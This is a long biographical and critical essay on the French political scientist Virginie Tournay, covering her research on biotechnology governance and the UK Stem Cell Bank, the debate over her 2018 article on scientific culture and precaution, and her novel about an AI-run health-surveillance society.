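# Virginie Tournay: political scientist, novelist and contributor to French defence foresight

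## Training, posts and research on the governance of biotechnology

Virginie Tournay is a French political scientist and novelist who studies how societies govern biotechnology, including who decides what a laboratory may do with cells from a human embryo and on what terms it may pass them to another laboratory. She is a research director, the senior rank, at the CNRS, France's national public research organisation, and works at CEVIPOF, a political research centre that the CNRS runs jointly with Sciences Po, a social sciences university in Paris. She has defended the authority of scientific expertise in the press and written a novel about a society controlled by an artificial intelligence. She also belonged to the Red Team Défense, a group of authors who imagined future threats for the French Ministry of Armed Forces.

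### Career and advisory posts

Tournay started in biology. She holds a DEA (a former French postgraduate research diploma) in cell biology and a doctorate in political science, according to the biographical note in Bourbier's interview for CEVIPOF, *Science*. The note doesn't include the year or university of the doctorate. An early sign of her change of discipline is her review *Jean-Paul Gaudillière, Inventer la biomédecine* (Tournay, 2003), written for the *Revue française de science politique* about a history of French and American biomedicine.

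By 2010 she was a CNRS researcher in Grenoble at Pacte, a laboratory attached to the city's institute of political studies. She still signed as *chargée de recherche*, the grade below research director, in a 2012 article. Bourbier's interview about Tournay's 2018 opinion article on scientific culture gives her present rank and centre, so she seems to have been promoted and moved to Paris between the 2012 article and the interview.

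The CNRS awarded Tournay its bronze medal in 2011 for her work in the sociology of institutions, according to *Virginie Tournay*, a profile by the arts organisation Luma. The medal rewards a researcher's first work and encourages them to continue it, according to the CNRS's *Les médailles de bronze*. Tournay's medal recognised her academic research and came before her public interventions on expertise.

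Chloé Chaudet's introduction to *J'ai voulu pointer des contradictions morales en faisant parler les corps* (Tournay and Chaudet, 2025) lists two advisory posts that Tournay had left and two that she held in October 2025, without giving years of service. Tournay formerly served as an expert on the CNRS's operational ethics committee and on the scientific committee of the High Council for Biotechnology, the former French advisory body on genetically modified organisms and other biotechnology. She was already a political scientist when she sat on the scientific committee, although the High Council had a separate committee for economic, ethical and social questions, according to the curriculum vitae of its former president, Noiville (2024).

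In 2025 she was a member of the scientific committee of OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices. She was also on the scientific committee of Futuribles International, a Paris think tank that studies long-term change and the options it leaves decision-makers. Futuribles' author page, *TOURNAY Virginie*, lists her as a scientific adviser.

### The politics of life

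Bourbier describes Tournay's subject as the politics of life. The phrase covers subjects ranging from how a state administers its citizens' bodies to the rules for regenerative medicine (repairing tissue with living cells), synthetic biology (designing organisms or parts of them for new functions) and gene editing (changing DNA at a chosen place). In *Institutionnaliser les technologies du vivant*, her introduction to an issue of the Montreal journal *Sociologie et sociétés*, Tournay (2010) gives a tighter definition, in which making life political means giving living things a public presence, by whatever process.

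Tournay asks how something that concerned one laboratory became an object that patients, companies and members of parliament argue about. Sociologists had usually asked what impact a biotechnology would have on society, as if laboratories delivered finished objects to an ignorant public. In her account, people have to persuade one another that a contested practice belongs to a stable category, and they do so in ethics committees, public consultations, administrative offices and scientific disciplines. The object's novelty does not explain the change, and the object does not need a medical use. Her issue of the journal included a study by Antoine Doré of the wolf, an animal that people in France rarely saw and began to argue about in public in the early 1990s.

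Living matter is harder to classify in this way than inert matter because cells and organisms multiply, do not copy themselves exactly and sometimes change in unforeseen ways. Tournay's example is the human embryo. It can be the product of an abortion, part of a fertility treatment or a source of stem cells, which can renew themselves and give rise to specialised cell types. Rules that suit an embryo in a fertility clinic may not suit it in a research laboratory. Scientific knowledge also changes. In the same issue, Jean-René Binet described how research on adult cells had altered the expectations about embryonic cells that French legislators relied on in 2004.

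Most of this matter is invisible to the people who argue about it; a pathogen, for example, can only be seen with a microscope. Tournay considers the microscope part of the politics, because anyone who presents a living thing to the public has to give it outlines and a category. Art can also do this, which connects her interest in images to her work on politics. In her interview with Chaudet, she describes research on how the arts show what the eye cannot see, using stem cells, genetically modified organisms and nano-objects (objects a few billionths of a metre across) as cases. Tournay and Leibing (2018), in *Ceci n'est pas une cellule souche*, took the stem cell from the laboratory to the museum. The title ("this is not a stem cell") echoes Magritte's painting of a pipe, and the subtitle presents the problem as understanding biological complexity. The publication list of one co-author,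 Mahalatchimy, places the article in a journal of science education.

In the 2010 introduction, Tournay holds that scientific descriptions and political decisions are hard to separate, and gives decisions about genetically modified organisms as the model case. This is in tension with her later public positions. She tells Bourbier that the risks of such organisms are a matter for specialists alone, while the choice of an agricultural model belongs to democratic debate. The two views are compatible, since the first describes how decisions are made and the second how they should be made. But if science and politics are hard to separate in practice, the boundary she recommends is harder to draw.

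### From embryo to standard product: the UK Stem Cell Bank

In her research on cells, Tournay studies how people agree in practice that they are all handling the same thing. In *De la bioéthique à l'action publique en matière de biotechnologies* (2006), she asks how scattered, informal medical practices with human cells became, over two decades, a single technology called "cell therapy". Much of her answer is that bioethics debates helped to form the technology. They attached a medical label to what was still a laboratory project, allowed people to treat stem cells as a technical object apart from the embryo, and sorted uses of a single technique into distinct categories. She pursued the French side of the question in *From standards to concerted programs of collective action* (2008).

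The same year, the French research funding agency (ANR) gave 180,000 euros over 48 months to a study of how health agencies regulate emerging uses of human stem cells. According to the project summary, *Les usages médicaux des cellules souches humaines à l'épreuve de la réglementation* (ANR, 2008), the study would pay particular attention to storage banks and traceability. Part of the grant funded *La United Kingdom Stem Cell Bank* (Tournay, Ott and colleagues, 2010), the most detailed case study among her articles.

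The bank began to take shape in 2003. Five years later it had about fifteen staff in a small building in the London suburbs, and more than sixty approved lines of human embryonic stem cells. (A line is a stable population of cells that can in theory divide indefinitely.) Research teams in many countries nevertheless accepted its procedures. Tournay and her co-authors wanted to know how such a small place became central to the international governance of these cells. They drew on interviews that Tournay conducted with the bank's staff in February 2008 and on internal documents that the staff supplied.

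A line passes several authorities on its way through the British system:

- The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses the British team that derives the line from an embryo, on condition that the team deposits the line in the bank.
- A steering committee then takes over ethical supervision and must approve every transfer of the cells.
- The Human Tissue Authority, which dates from 2004, licenses the banking itself. Its remit has included stem cell lines since 2007.
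- The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency comes in when the cells are to become a manufactured product.

Each stage adds a code. An ordinary tissue bank can manage with one identification number from donor to recipient. For an embryonic line, the staff need a chain of tables linking the number of the centre where the couple donated the embryo, the line's name and licence, the committee's code and the bank's accession number. They also add the results of quality checks. The chain keeps the donor anonymous and the cells traceable, but successive recoding makes it harder to find information about the donor's genetic predispositions and way of life, which a doctor may need to judge the risk to a patient. The staff had not resolved this problem in 2008.

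Inside the building, the staff look for cells that have been frozen and handled as little as possible. They freeze a small stock, the "pre-master bank", and set one sample aside as an archive that nobody may use. At this point they check only that the cells are alive, have the right form and are free of bacteria. The staff then grow a larger "master bank" and assign it to research or clinical use, depending on how the depositor obtained the line and on the risk of viruses. Samples go through three small laboratories for culture, multiplication and freezing, and come back as stock for distribution.

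The bank grows its first distribution stock by the depositor's method but may depart from that method for later stocks. Throughout, the cell line should keep its form, chromosomes, characteristic markers and capacity to turn into other cell types. When staff find a change, they record it and send the cells out with a notice of it rather than destroying them. The bank standardises the procedure and the record because biology does not allow it to promise identical cells. This standardisation was still unfinished in 2008, when British researchers and the bank disagreed about how much of each sample to test.

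Only British teams have to deposit their stem cell lines, but many foreign teams applied too. They did so even though the paperwork includes separate agreements between depositor, bank and recipient, and a team that deposits a line must then apply for permission to work on its own cells. Tournay and colleagues attribute the foreign applications to the benefits of depositing. The steering committee issues a certificate of provenance and good practice that researchers can cite in publications and grant applications. The bank pays for storage and multiplication, which are expensive, and claims no intellectual property. Under its rules, it also cannot derive lines, do basic stem cell research or set a sale price, so depositors need not fear it as a competitor.

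The authors draw from this a general pattern for how an institution spreads: "collect, centralise, constrain, calibrate and repeat". Each new deposit makes the bank's format more useful to the next team. They add that the way the work is organised also encourages hope of treatment. Clinical-grade and research-grade cells go through nearly the same steps, so treatment can look like the next stage of a process already under way, even though the bank was far from supplying anything a doctor could inject.

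The description of the procedures is convincing, since it comes from the staff who ran them. The explanation of the bank's success is weaker. The evidence about foreign teams' motives comes from the bank's employees and documents, and the article leaves the question of why such a bank arose in Britain to another study. It names some likely factors: permissive law, close attention to product safety, bureaucratic tradition, non-profit public status and compulsory deposit. Any of these might account for much of the bank's attraction, and without a second bank for comparison the article cannot separate their effect from that of the routines. Tournay later turned from public banks to private producers in Tournay, Rial-Sebbag and colleagues (2013), *Producing 'Human Elements Based Medical Technologies' in Biotech Companies*.

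### Institutions "without edges or seams"

It is hard to say where the stem cell bank ends, because the licences, codes, agreements and cells that make it work are spread over several authorities and many countries. Tournay thinks this is true of institutions in general. In *De quelques usages savants de la notion d'institution* (Tournay, 2012), she grants that a boundary is useful for classification, but argues that it disappears when an observer looks closely at who exchanges what with whom. She takes the idea from the French jurist Maurice Hauriou, who in the 1890s wrote of a "social matter" that can be more or less organised, and from his follower Georges Renard. She also sees it as close to the work of the sociologist Bruno Latour, who studied the links between people and things and refused to treat "society" as a separate domain.

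Tournay holds that an institution and the problem it addresses take shape together. The more familiar explanation, that people create an institution to meet a need in society, assumes that the need arises outside the institution. She argues that biotechnology became a political question partly through the ethics and expert bodies whose members were there to represent the interests concerned, and who helped to form a public by representing it. She is also wary of inferring beliefs from collective behaviour, and relies on Nicolas Mariot's research on cheering crowds, which found that people often applaud at official ceremonies without privately agreeing with the cause.

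Tournay's 127-page textbook, *Sociologie des institutions* (2011), compares this approach with its rivals. Émile Durkheim, for instance, held that institutions exist outside individual minds, whereas Tournay stresses the continuing activity by which a group organises itself. In a review also titled *Sociologie des institutions*, Garcia (2011) called the book indispensable for defining a notion that researchers often use without explanation, but thought that readers who know sociology would struggle without a solid grounding in political science.

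A year later Tournay put the theory into a dialogue, *S'il te plaît, dessine-moi une institution* ("Please draw me an institution"). Penelope, a doctoral student working on European hospital policy, tries to draw an institution for her cousin Tiresias, a theoretical physicist. She finds that a hospital extends beyond its walls and that the connections among its people, activities and objects hold it together. By the last act the cousins describe institutions as curvatures of space and time that exist only as long as the people they address take part. Doré (2013), a sympathetic reader who had written the study of the wolf for Tournay's journal issue, admired the book's ambition in *Virginie Tournay. S'il te plaît, dessine-moi une institution* but doubted that Tiresias had helped Penelope much. She still had to find ways to test so complicated a construction against evidence, and then defend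 it before political scientists.

The sociologist Lise Demailly rejects the approach itself. In *Penser ensemble le changement des institutions et celui de leur environnement* (2019), she places herself at the opposite pole from Tournay's "hyperempiricist" position, whatever the quality of its descriptions. She thinks sociologists should look for structures and regularities rather than be fascinated by the endless variety of institutions. She presents the difference as partly one of sociological taste and does not argue her case in full.

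Tournay had conceded part of the point in a passage of the textbook that Garcia quotes, where she says that approaches like her own must still reconcile the blur of processes with the need to state some order. The stem cell study is her attempt to do that, and it does find a regularity, so Demailly's label does not quite fit it. Doré's difficulty remains, because the five verbs that describe the bank would describe a blood service or a land registry about as well. To explain why this bank succeeded, Tournay would need a case in which people did all five things and other teams still stayed away.

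## The authority of scientific expertise: her case and the replies

In February 2018 Tournay published an opinion article in the French *Huffington Post*, "La culture scientifique est à reconquérir" ("Scientific culture must be won back"). In French debate, scientific culture means the public's knowledge of science and its attitude to scientific work and institutions. Tournay argued that this culture was declining and that an exaggerated idea of precaution was holding back useful technologies. Several national newspapers had earlier refused the article or asked for changes.

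Accounts differ on how many people signed Tournay's article. In the interview for CEVIPOF, Bourbier counts about sixty co-signatories. *French scientists revolt*, a sympathetic editorial in European Scientist from March 2018, gives forty, but it uses the same round number for a second petition that Science Technologies Action published a week later. Sixty is more likely, since Bourbier was writing for Tournay's own research centre and only about her article.

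Both petitions referred to a parliamentary resolution of February 2017, which called for more science teaching, more science on public television and radio, and more attention to OPECST's reports. Tournay, who sat on OPECST's scientific committee, complained that members of parliament took little notice of those reports.

### Valuing science and trusting scientists

Tournay told Bourbier that most French people think well of science because they associate it with progress and well-being. But she says they distrust the data and how researchers and institutions produce them. She distinguishes this distrust from opposition to new technologies, which she thinks has always existed, and says the discrediting of scientific institutions has grown in recent decades.

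Recent surveys make it possible to test the distinction. The polling company Viavoice questioned 2,000 adults, selected by quotas to represent the French population, for *Le Baromètre de l'esprit critique* (2026). The survey was for Universcience, the public body that runs two large science museums in Paris. A different company, OpinionWay, questioned a sample of the same size for *Le Baromètre de l'esprit critique* (2025).

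| Share of adults who agree that | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| science makes useful new technologies possible | 82% | 84% |
| science helps people understand the world | 80% | 81% |
| science improves living conditions | 79% | 81% |
| scientists follow strict ethical rules | 62% | 62% |
| the scientific community is independent in validating its results | 53% | 48% |
| science is the only reliable source of knowledge about the world | 52% | 47% |

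The gap that Tournay described exists. More than four in five adults see the benefits of science, but fewer than half think that scientists validate their results independently. That share is lower among women (42%) than among men (53%).

"Distrust" is too strong a word for some of this, though. Only 24% of adults deny that scientists follow strict ethical rules, while another 14% don't know. In Ipsos – Institut Sapiens' *Baromètre sur la science et la société* (2024), about three in four respondents trusted public-sector researchers to solve current problems. Fear of scientists' power is also a poor measure of hostility. People aged 15 to 24, whom Viavoice surveyed separately, are more likely than adults in general to think that this power could make scientists dangerous (65% against 61%), but also that scientists follow strict ethical rules (70% against 62%).

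It is harder to say whether the problem is getting worse. Two random samples of 2,000 people could easily differ by three points by chance, so chance probably does not fully explain a fall of five points. But the change of pollster may account for it, because companies recruit respondents differently. The sociologist Michel Dubois, who sits on the survey's scientific committee, had already traced the doubts about independence to the Covid period when he commented on the 2025 results in the Ministère de la Culture's *L'esprit critique exploré à la loupe*. If he is right, much of what these surveys measure is more recent than Tournay's article and cannot be what she observed in 2018. However, he told Le Monde (2021) that the public had lost some of its familiarity with science and technology over about thirty years, and he questioned how schools teach them.

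### The information market

Tournay blames the change mainly on excessive media exposure and a "deregulated" market in information, where small groups can reach a large audience. She cites YouTube videos, watched by several hundred thousand people, that cast doubt on chemotherapy or claim that chickpeas improve sexual performance. She relies here on the sociologist Gérald Bronner, who has studied how digital media amplify very active minorities.

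Tournay's claim that the internet makes minorities louder is easy to accept. She also thinks that the noise changes how everyone else judges scientific evaluation, but a count of views cannot establish that. Dubois said in an interview with Amcsti (2023), a network of French science outreach organisations, that his colleagues too often mistake what mobilised minorities say online for the general public's attitude. In the 2026 survey, 30% of adults got information from social networks, and only 29% of those users trusted them.

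False beliefs are nevertheless common, even among people who trust scientific institutions. In a 2025 OpinionWay survey, more than eight in ten adults accepted at least one of the false statements about food, and 58% thought that a "detox" cure worked, yet 71% trusted public health and research bodies on the subject. The popularity of a false claim is therefore weak evidence for the distrust Tournay describes.

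Her sharpest critic also thinks that the information market is deregulated, but blames different people. Jérôme Santolini is a biologist and a board member of Sciences citoyennes, an association that campaigns for public participation in science. In *Une information scientifique au service de la démocratie* (Santolini, 2021), he compares the market to a Wild West where anyone can claim scientific authority. He is mainly concerned with groups that claim to defend science while promoting technology and industry. His examples include Institut Sapiens, the think tank behind the 2024 Ipsos survey, and the Association française pour l'information scientifique. Another is NoFakeScience, a collective whose appeal for neutral science reporting, he says, ended up as publicity for genetically modified organisms and the weedkiller glyphosate.

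Santolini takes part of this from *Les Gardiens de la raison* ("The Guardians of Reason", 2020), by the journalists Stéphane Foucart and Stéphane Horel and the sociologist Sylvain Laurens. Houdart writes in *One Lab Coat Does Not a Scientist Make* (2023) that the book describes how lobbyists hide behind non-governmental organisations and use the defence of reason to serve industry. Santolini cites the book for its cases of misused scientific authority and does not attribute his criticism of Tournay to it. The book's thesis concerns the motives and funding of some people who make arguments like hers. Even if correct, it doesn't show that Tournay acts for industry or that her examples are wrong.

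### Precautionary populism

Tournay then turns from public opinion to government. The precautionary principle, which France added to its constitution in 2005, calls on authorities to act against a possible serious harm before scientists are certain of it. Tournay accepts the principle but thinks that "precautionary populism", a term she takes from Bronner, has distorted it. The precautionary part is a habit of overestimating small probabilities, which she sums up as "I believe everything I fear". It becomes populism when politicians act on that error. They then put off decisions, and research in Europe dries up, especially in biotechnology.

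Her main example is the hepatitis B vaccine. In the 1990s a rumour linked the injections to multiple sclerosis, and the French vaccination campaign stopped. Fewer people got the vaccine as a result, which weakened herd immunity, the protection that unvaccinated people get when enough of those around them are immune. The case suits her argument well because the precaution itself harmed health, which a government can miss if it considers only the risks of the vaccine and not those of the disease.

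The second example is a thought experiment about the 1967 law that authorised the contraceptive pill in France. Tournay asks whether parliament could pass it today with only the scientific knowledge of that time. She thinks that consultations about unknown effects on women's health would probably prevent it, because French institutions now try to exclude all uncertainty. In her view, these institutions have changed much more than people's relationship to new technologies has.

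This is suggestive, but nobody can check it, and Tournay considers only the drawbacks of consultation. Consultation might have delayed the law, but it might also have led doctors to monitor the first users more closely.

In the article, she warns against routinely banning many things, including vaccines, medicines, microwaves, electricity meters, red meat, fertilisers, gluten and weather satellites. Banning all of them would do more harm than good, but they raise different questions. Fertilisers can pollute rivers, for instance, whereas most people can eat gluten safely.

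The French Physical Society declined to support the article because it found the argument too simple. When the society later consulted its members, only forty replied, under 1.5% of the membership. Four in five of them shared its reservations, but so few replies are weak evidence of what French physicists in general think. Critics complained that Tournay had confused research, scientific culture and the technological uses of science, and that such an appeal to authority could backfire. Her supporters often conceded these faults but still wanted the society to take a firm public stand against obscurantism.

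The science journalist Sylvestre Huet objected on his blog that Tournay gave no example of a useful or necessary precaution. Without one, he thought, opponents could easily caricature the appeal as an order to accept whatever industry and the state propose. He cited the Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters, and the cigarette manufacturers who deliberately spread doubt about the dangers of smoking. The tobacco case fits poorly with Tournay's explanation, because the public underestimated a large risk and companies encouraged the mistake.

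In the interview, she partly corrected this omission by saying that whistle-blowers had been necessary over asbestos and contaminated blood. But she does not provide a test for distinguishing those warnings from the hepatitis B rumour before the facts are known, which the concept of precautionary populism needs. The surveys cannot settle this part of her case either, because they measure what people think of scientists. Showing that fear paralyses government would require tracing particular decisions.

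### Who decides about risk

Tournay's remedy is a division of labour. For genetically modified organisms, she recommends that experts alone judge the risks and citizens choose the agricultural model, and she applies the same principle to health and environmental risks in general. In her view, politicians should ignore people who spread unfounded fears, and experts should neither make the political decision nor judge its outcome. Experts should also explain what they don't know, and expose any uncertainty that comes from negligence or conflicts of interest. She still sees no simple answer to some questions, such as whether the state should ban the sale of homeopathic products, though she doubts that homeopathy is scientific.

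She would use participatory procedures sparingly. She says CEVIPOF's surveys of political trust show that people facing food or environmental risks do not necessarily want to join the debate, but do want stronger guarantees about the expertise. Her example of participation gone wrong is a New Zealand law that obliges the government to answer citizens' requests. In 2014 it led the prime minister, John Key, to prove with the help of a doctor and a vet that he was not an alien. This example shows that some requests are absurd, but few advocates of public consultation would deny that.

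Santolini attacks the division itself. He argues that people who call their opponents "anti-science" are usually defending products, such as genetically modified crops and pesticides, and the products' supposed benefits to society, rather than scientific knowledge. By confusing the two, they make rejecting a product look like rejecting science, which cuts short a debate that belongs to citizens.

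This is only half fair to Tournay, since she explicitly leaves the choice of agricultural model to citizens. But she also treats genetically modified organisms as a matter for experts, and his objection is persuasive there. The environmental risk of a crop that tolerates a weedkiller depends partly on how much weedkiller farmers spray, which depends on how they farm. Experts can estimate the damage under each farming system, but how much damage is acceptable, and in return for what, is a political question.

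Cédric Villani, the mathematician who was then president of OPECST, described the difficulty at a conference whose proceedings appear in Fondation Res Publica's *La politique de Recherche, enjeu pour l'avenir* (2023). At meetings with farmers near Paris, members of a farming union asked him, as a scientist, to confirm that agriculture would collapse without pesticides. Young researchers asked him to say that failing to cut pesticides drastically would lead to catastrophe. Both groups wanted scientific authority for a choice between ways of farming.

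Many citizens would give experts more power than Tournay would. In the 2026 survey, 54% of adults agreed that scientists, in their own fields, are best placed to know what is good for citizens.

### The proposed High Authority and her later position

Santolini's strongest accusation is about Tournay's project for a "High Authority for Scientific Culture". He says the project gave the groups he criticises their theoretical framework, and that it aims to make one view of the world irrefutable by treating anyone who disagrees as an enemy of reason. He does not say who would have sat on the authority or what powers it would have had, and refers readers to his own November 2020 article. Its powers cannot be inferred from the name, because French public bodies called high authorities have very different powers.

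Tournay's other proposals are milder. In the 2018 article she proposed a mediation body, working largely online, to assist journalists, politicians and associations and to interest students and the public in science. Some of the physicists who replied to their society's consultation found these recommendations timid. Such a body could advise a newspaper but not make it change a story. Santolini's fear of an official truth would be justified if the High Authority had power over what others publish, but nothing he reports about the project shows that it did.

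She set out her position more fully in a talk at the Res Publica conference in late 2020. She named no critics, but parts of the talk answer them. She said that the crisis is first institutional and political, that ignorance is more likely a symptom of it, and that people no longer connect scientific progress with the general interest. She compared science without respected institutions to the Cheshire Cat's smile in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which remains after the cat has gone. In her comparison, the public hears scientific statements but sees no institution behind them, and so treats them as opinions.

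This changes her account of fear. In the interview, she treated precautionary populism as an error about probabilities, but in the talk she said that support for the drug chloroquine as a Covid treatment reflected resentment of the medical establishment and tensions between Paris and the provinces. She added that scientific arguments will not persuade a committed opponent of vaccination. She also said that toxicologists and epidemiologists are more exposed than astrophysicists because they have to speak about what might happen later. They can report finding no sign of harm, but they can never prove that there will be none.

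Tournay also rejected government by science more firmly than one would guess from Santolini's criticism. She said that making science the organising principle of a society leads to totalitarianism, and that governments still had several options in light of the scientific data on Covid. She discussed the subject again in July 2023 at the round table recorded in OPECST's *La place de la science dans la décision politique* (2023). The other speakers included Villani and Jean-François Delfraissy, who had chaired the government's scientific council on Covid.

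Foucart, in remarks that Le Monde quoted, called it an illusion to think that more scientific culture would cure distrust, and Tournay no longer expects popular science alone to do so. But they disagree about the cause. Foucart thinks people distrust politicians who use science for their own ends, while Tournay thinks scientific institutions have lost their place in a shared national story. She therefore wants research bodies, academies, science education associations and YouTubers to work together under a recognisable institutional "face". Santolini wants an open forum where people compare different kinds of knowledge, and he denies that anyone can speak for science as a whole. His forum would have trouble with a case like the hepatitis B rumour, because he is suspicious of claims of scientific consensus and does not explain how participants would dismiss a false claim.

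Many people already doubt that scientists are independent, and the closer coordination among institutions that Tournay proposes could increase those doubts if the public thought that ministers or companies were directing it. In her talk, she explained how the institutions should cooperate, but not how they would show that they were independent.

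## Civilisation 0.0: a society run by an artificial intelligence

Tournay published *Civilisation 0.0* a year before her 2020 talk against government by science. The novel is about a society that an artificial intelligence runs for the sake of its members' health, and most of them feel freer as a result.

The 2025 interview by Tournay and Chaudet, in an issue of the literary journal *Fixxion* on spy novels, presents *Civilisation 0.0* as Tournay's second novel but does not name the first. Chaudet probably had in mind *S'il te plaît, dessine-moi une institution*, the dialogue between Penelope and Tiresias, which the same publisher, Glyphe, brought out in 2012. "Novel" is a loose word for this book, which Luma calls a philosophical tale and Doré treats as a play, with three acts of three scenes each. Doré found the two roles unequal, since the physicist leads the conversation and comes close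 to pedantry while the political scientist hesitates.

Both books deal with the connections that, according to the dialogue, hold an institution together. In the novel, nearly all the connections in society run through digital systems, and Tournay makes them fail. Several searches turned up no review of the novel, so the fullest account of its plot and meaning is the one she gives in the interview.

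### Li-La and the e-Guthrie chip

The story opens in France in 2062. An artificial intelligence called Li-La monitors and regulates all of humanity's behaviour, through everything from road signs to the connections in people's brains. Its task is to optimise the population's biological security. Li-La narrates the beginning of the book, until a worldwide computer failure silences it. A man called Noah gradually takes over the narration, first in the third person and then in the first.

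By this time states have lost control. Their ageing administrations could not cope with a world war over data that cut across all their departments, and large digital companies took their place. Tournay calls this a digital neo-feudalism. Public authority survives only in and through these companies.

Li-La depends on tiny devices inside people's bodies that supply precise data continuously. The most important is a chip called the e-Guthrie. The name recalls the Guthrie test, the heel-prick blood test that hospitals use to screen newborn babies. Its designers intended it for medicine, but in the novel it also does the following:

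- It records how much energy each citizen uses, so that the authorities can share out electricity fairly when the supply is disrupted.
- It helps to keep people safe when they travel.
- It measures the effect of urban pollution on them.
- It holds civil, social and economic data as well as biological data.

Each of these uses is easy to defend, but together they remove the boundaries between health, energy, transport, the environment and security, because one device now serves all of them. Tournay says she wanted to push the model of the French philosopher Michel Foucault to its extreme. He described how modern states came to govern by managing the health, births and deaths of whole populations.

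### Four ideas of freedom

Tournay portrays four generations. The oldest, who took part in the protests of May 1968, have died, but their ideas remain. The next, called *papelards* after a slang word for paper, are about a hundred years old and are the last people who remember the late twentieth century.

| Generation | Relation to the chip | Idea of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| May 1968 | died before the story begins | books, free sex and no surveillance |
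| *Papelards* | refuse it | an imperfect body that nobody has measured |
| Noah's, aged about fifty | have had it since they came of age | divided |
| Young gendarmes, aged about twenty | have had it since birth | being traceable, and therefore healthy, safe and part of society |

Some *papelards* devote themselves to old Bugattis, which other people regard as diabolical because they run on oil. The young gendarmes do not understand why anyone would drive a vehicle, go to a polling station or open a book. They see a book as a fixed store of knowledge, useless when survival depends on constantly changing data. They also have no concept of spying, because they do not distinguish between private and public life.

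Noah's generation is the most divided, because its members grew up without the chip and remember paper to varying degrees. They like technology but have strong reservations about the promises of the data economy. If the network fails in about 2062, Noah was born around 2012 and received his chip around 2030. The people Tournay imagines as torn between the two worlds are therefore teenagers now.

### Olympe and the collapse

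Some of the *papelards* founded Olympe, a county whose inhabitants live in seclusion and refuse any device that stores or transmits data. Their technology is roughly that of the early 1980s, just before personal computers became common. Olympe looks harmonious, but its leaders manipulate and watch people without their consent, and suppress both privacy and freedom of conscience. Tournay points out that this is closer to spying in the usual sense than anything Li-La does, because the leaders deliberately extract information that people are trying to keep secret.

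Women do badly in both societies. In the connected world the chip leaves them no private space, and in Olympe a romantic idea of Nature assigns them a particular role. Tournay also invents a 2028 law, "Second-chance life", which technology-minded feminists demand so that women can become men and have children later in life. The law does not make them happier. Tournay concludes that technology can accompany the feminist struggle but cannot settle it, and that each generation has to fight it again.

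When the digital infrastructure fails, society falls into barbarism in less than two weeks. Tournay explains that the system directs every moment of individual and collective life, so its loss affects everything at once. She also says that putting digital technology into people's bodies changes the nature of a society's resilience without improving or reducing it. The two statements are compatible if resilience depends on the kind of shock. The chip helps people through an illness or a power cut, but not when the network itself goes down.

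The two-week figure is invented, and the interview offers no evidence for it. The gendarmes do suggest how such a collapse might happen, since people who have never driven or used a paper record have nothing to fall back on. But if so, much of the danger comes from losing older skills and back-up systems, which a government could preserve without removing any chips.

### The patient and the free chip

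To explain why people would accept such a system, Tournay asks her readers to imagine that they oppose unrestrained free markets and the replacement of public services by private companies, and then learn that they have cancer. The digital giants offer them a free implanted chip that would continuously adapt their treatment to their biological measurements and encourage them to exercise. Tournay asks whether they would refuse it if the only condition were that they wear trainers sponsored by a big brand.

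Tournay clearly expects them to accept. She concludes that people care more about what a service does for their bodies than about who controls the data or any political morality. She describes the whole novel as a story in which bodily needs thwart moral principles.

The example is persuasive about what a sick person would do, but it doesn't support everything she concludes from it. The patient chooses between this chip and no chip, so accepting it shows only that they value treatment more than their data and their choice of shoes. Testing whether patients care who controls the data would require also offering them the same chip from a public hospital, which many might prefer. Patients could also accept the company's offer in order to stay alive and still vote for a law against such offers, without necessarily contradicting themselves.

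The example is also more limited than the society in the novel. The patient agrees to a cancer treatment, whereas the e-Guthrie goes on to track electricity use and journeys. The patient is an adult who can refuse, but the gendarmes received their chips at birth, so somebody else decided for them. Tournay's case for acceptance is strongest for a dying adult and weakest for a healthy baby, and by 2062 the system depends on people who were given chips as babies.

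### Is the feeling of freedom real?

In the interview, Tournay describes characters in 2062 who dismiss today's worries about privacy as false problems that come from ideology or party politics. They find the constant collection of their biological data reassuring and care much more about social inequality. Tournay uses these beliefs to show how far values could reverse, and does not say that they are correct.

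Tournay herself says that technology is not bad in itself, that it does not threaten human autonomy, and that the chip changes the political bond between people without taking away their freedom to choose. She also rejects the idea that her characters are alienated, in the sense that technology has such a hold on them that they have consented to a sophisticated instrument of oppression. In her view, they feel free because they are objectively better off. They live longer and in better health, and they get as much support as possible when technology cannot prevent a misfortune.

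One can accept all of that and still doubt the conclusion, because people often adjust their wishes to a situation they cannot leave and then sincerely report that they are content. Philosophers call these wishes adaptive preferences. Better health does not show that the characters are free of them, because a system can be good for people's bodies and also shape what they are able to want. The gendarmes are an obvious case, since Tournay says they cannot conceive of freedom without being traceable. Their approval of the system is therefore weak evidence that they would choose it.

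Tournay could reasonably reply that upbringing shapes everyone's wishes. The *papelards* love their unmeasured bodies because they grew up in the twentieth century, so if upbringing were enough to discredit a preference, theirs would be discredited too. It makes more sense to ask whether people who had known a decent alternative would still want the system. Noah's generation comes closest to meeting this condition, since its members spent their childhood without the chip. They use it and are fairly favourable to technology, which supports Tournay's case, although their reservations count against it.

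But the novel contains no decent alternative. Those who refuse the chip or tamper with it die earlier, Olympe is a tyranny, and the loss of the network brings barbarism. Preferring the chip is therefore sensible, but not necessarily a free choice. Tournay also decided all these outcomes. She acknowledges elsewhere in the interview that nobody can refute fiction as they could a scientific statement. For the same reason, her characters' contentment is not evidence about real people.

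Tournay's reading of the book is darker than her remark about alienation suggests. She says that none of the characters has a way out, and that they show little capacity to free themselves from a social structure that seems fundamentally flawed. Many critics of surveillance would call that alienation. Perhaps she means only that the technology does not cause it, since the people of Olympe are just as trapped. That position is easier to defend, but it means accepting that a person can feel free in the connected world without being free. She also says it is no longer clear whether this future is "objectively" dystopian, but by the standard of her 2020 talk, a society organised around a technical measure of health would risk totalitarianism whatever its members felt.

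### Zuboff, companies and the state

Chaudet asked how the novel relates to the work of Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar who developed the concept of surveillance capitalism. Tournay understands this as a general trade in personal data that digital tools make easier and that damages democratic structures based on the rule of law. She agrees with Zuboff's approach but assigns no moral responsibility to the technology or even to its use. She adds that her novel is much more pessimistic, because its characters cannot escape, whatever the level of technology.

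Tournay and Zuboff remain quite close if only the technology is cleared of blame, since on Tournay's summary Zuboff's target is the trade in data. Clearing the use of technology is a much bigger step, because companies choose to sell personal data, and that is a use of technology. If nobody is responsible for the use, it is hard to see what remains of the criticism that Tournay says she shares. The two kinds of pessimism also have different practical consequences. A parliament can regulate a harmful trade, but no law would help if social life itself were the problem, as Tournay suggests when she calls it deadly and disappointing at every level of technology.

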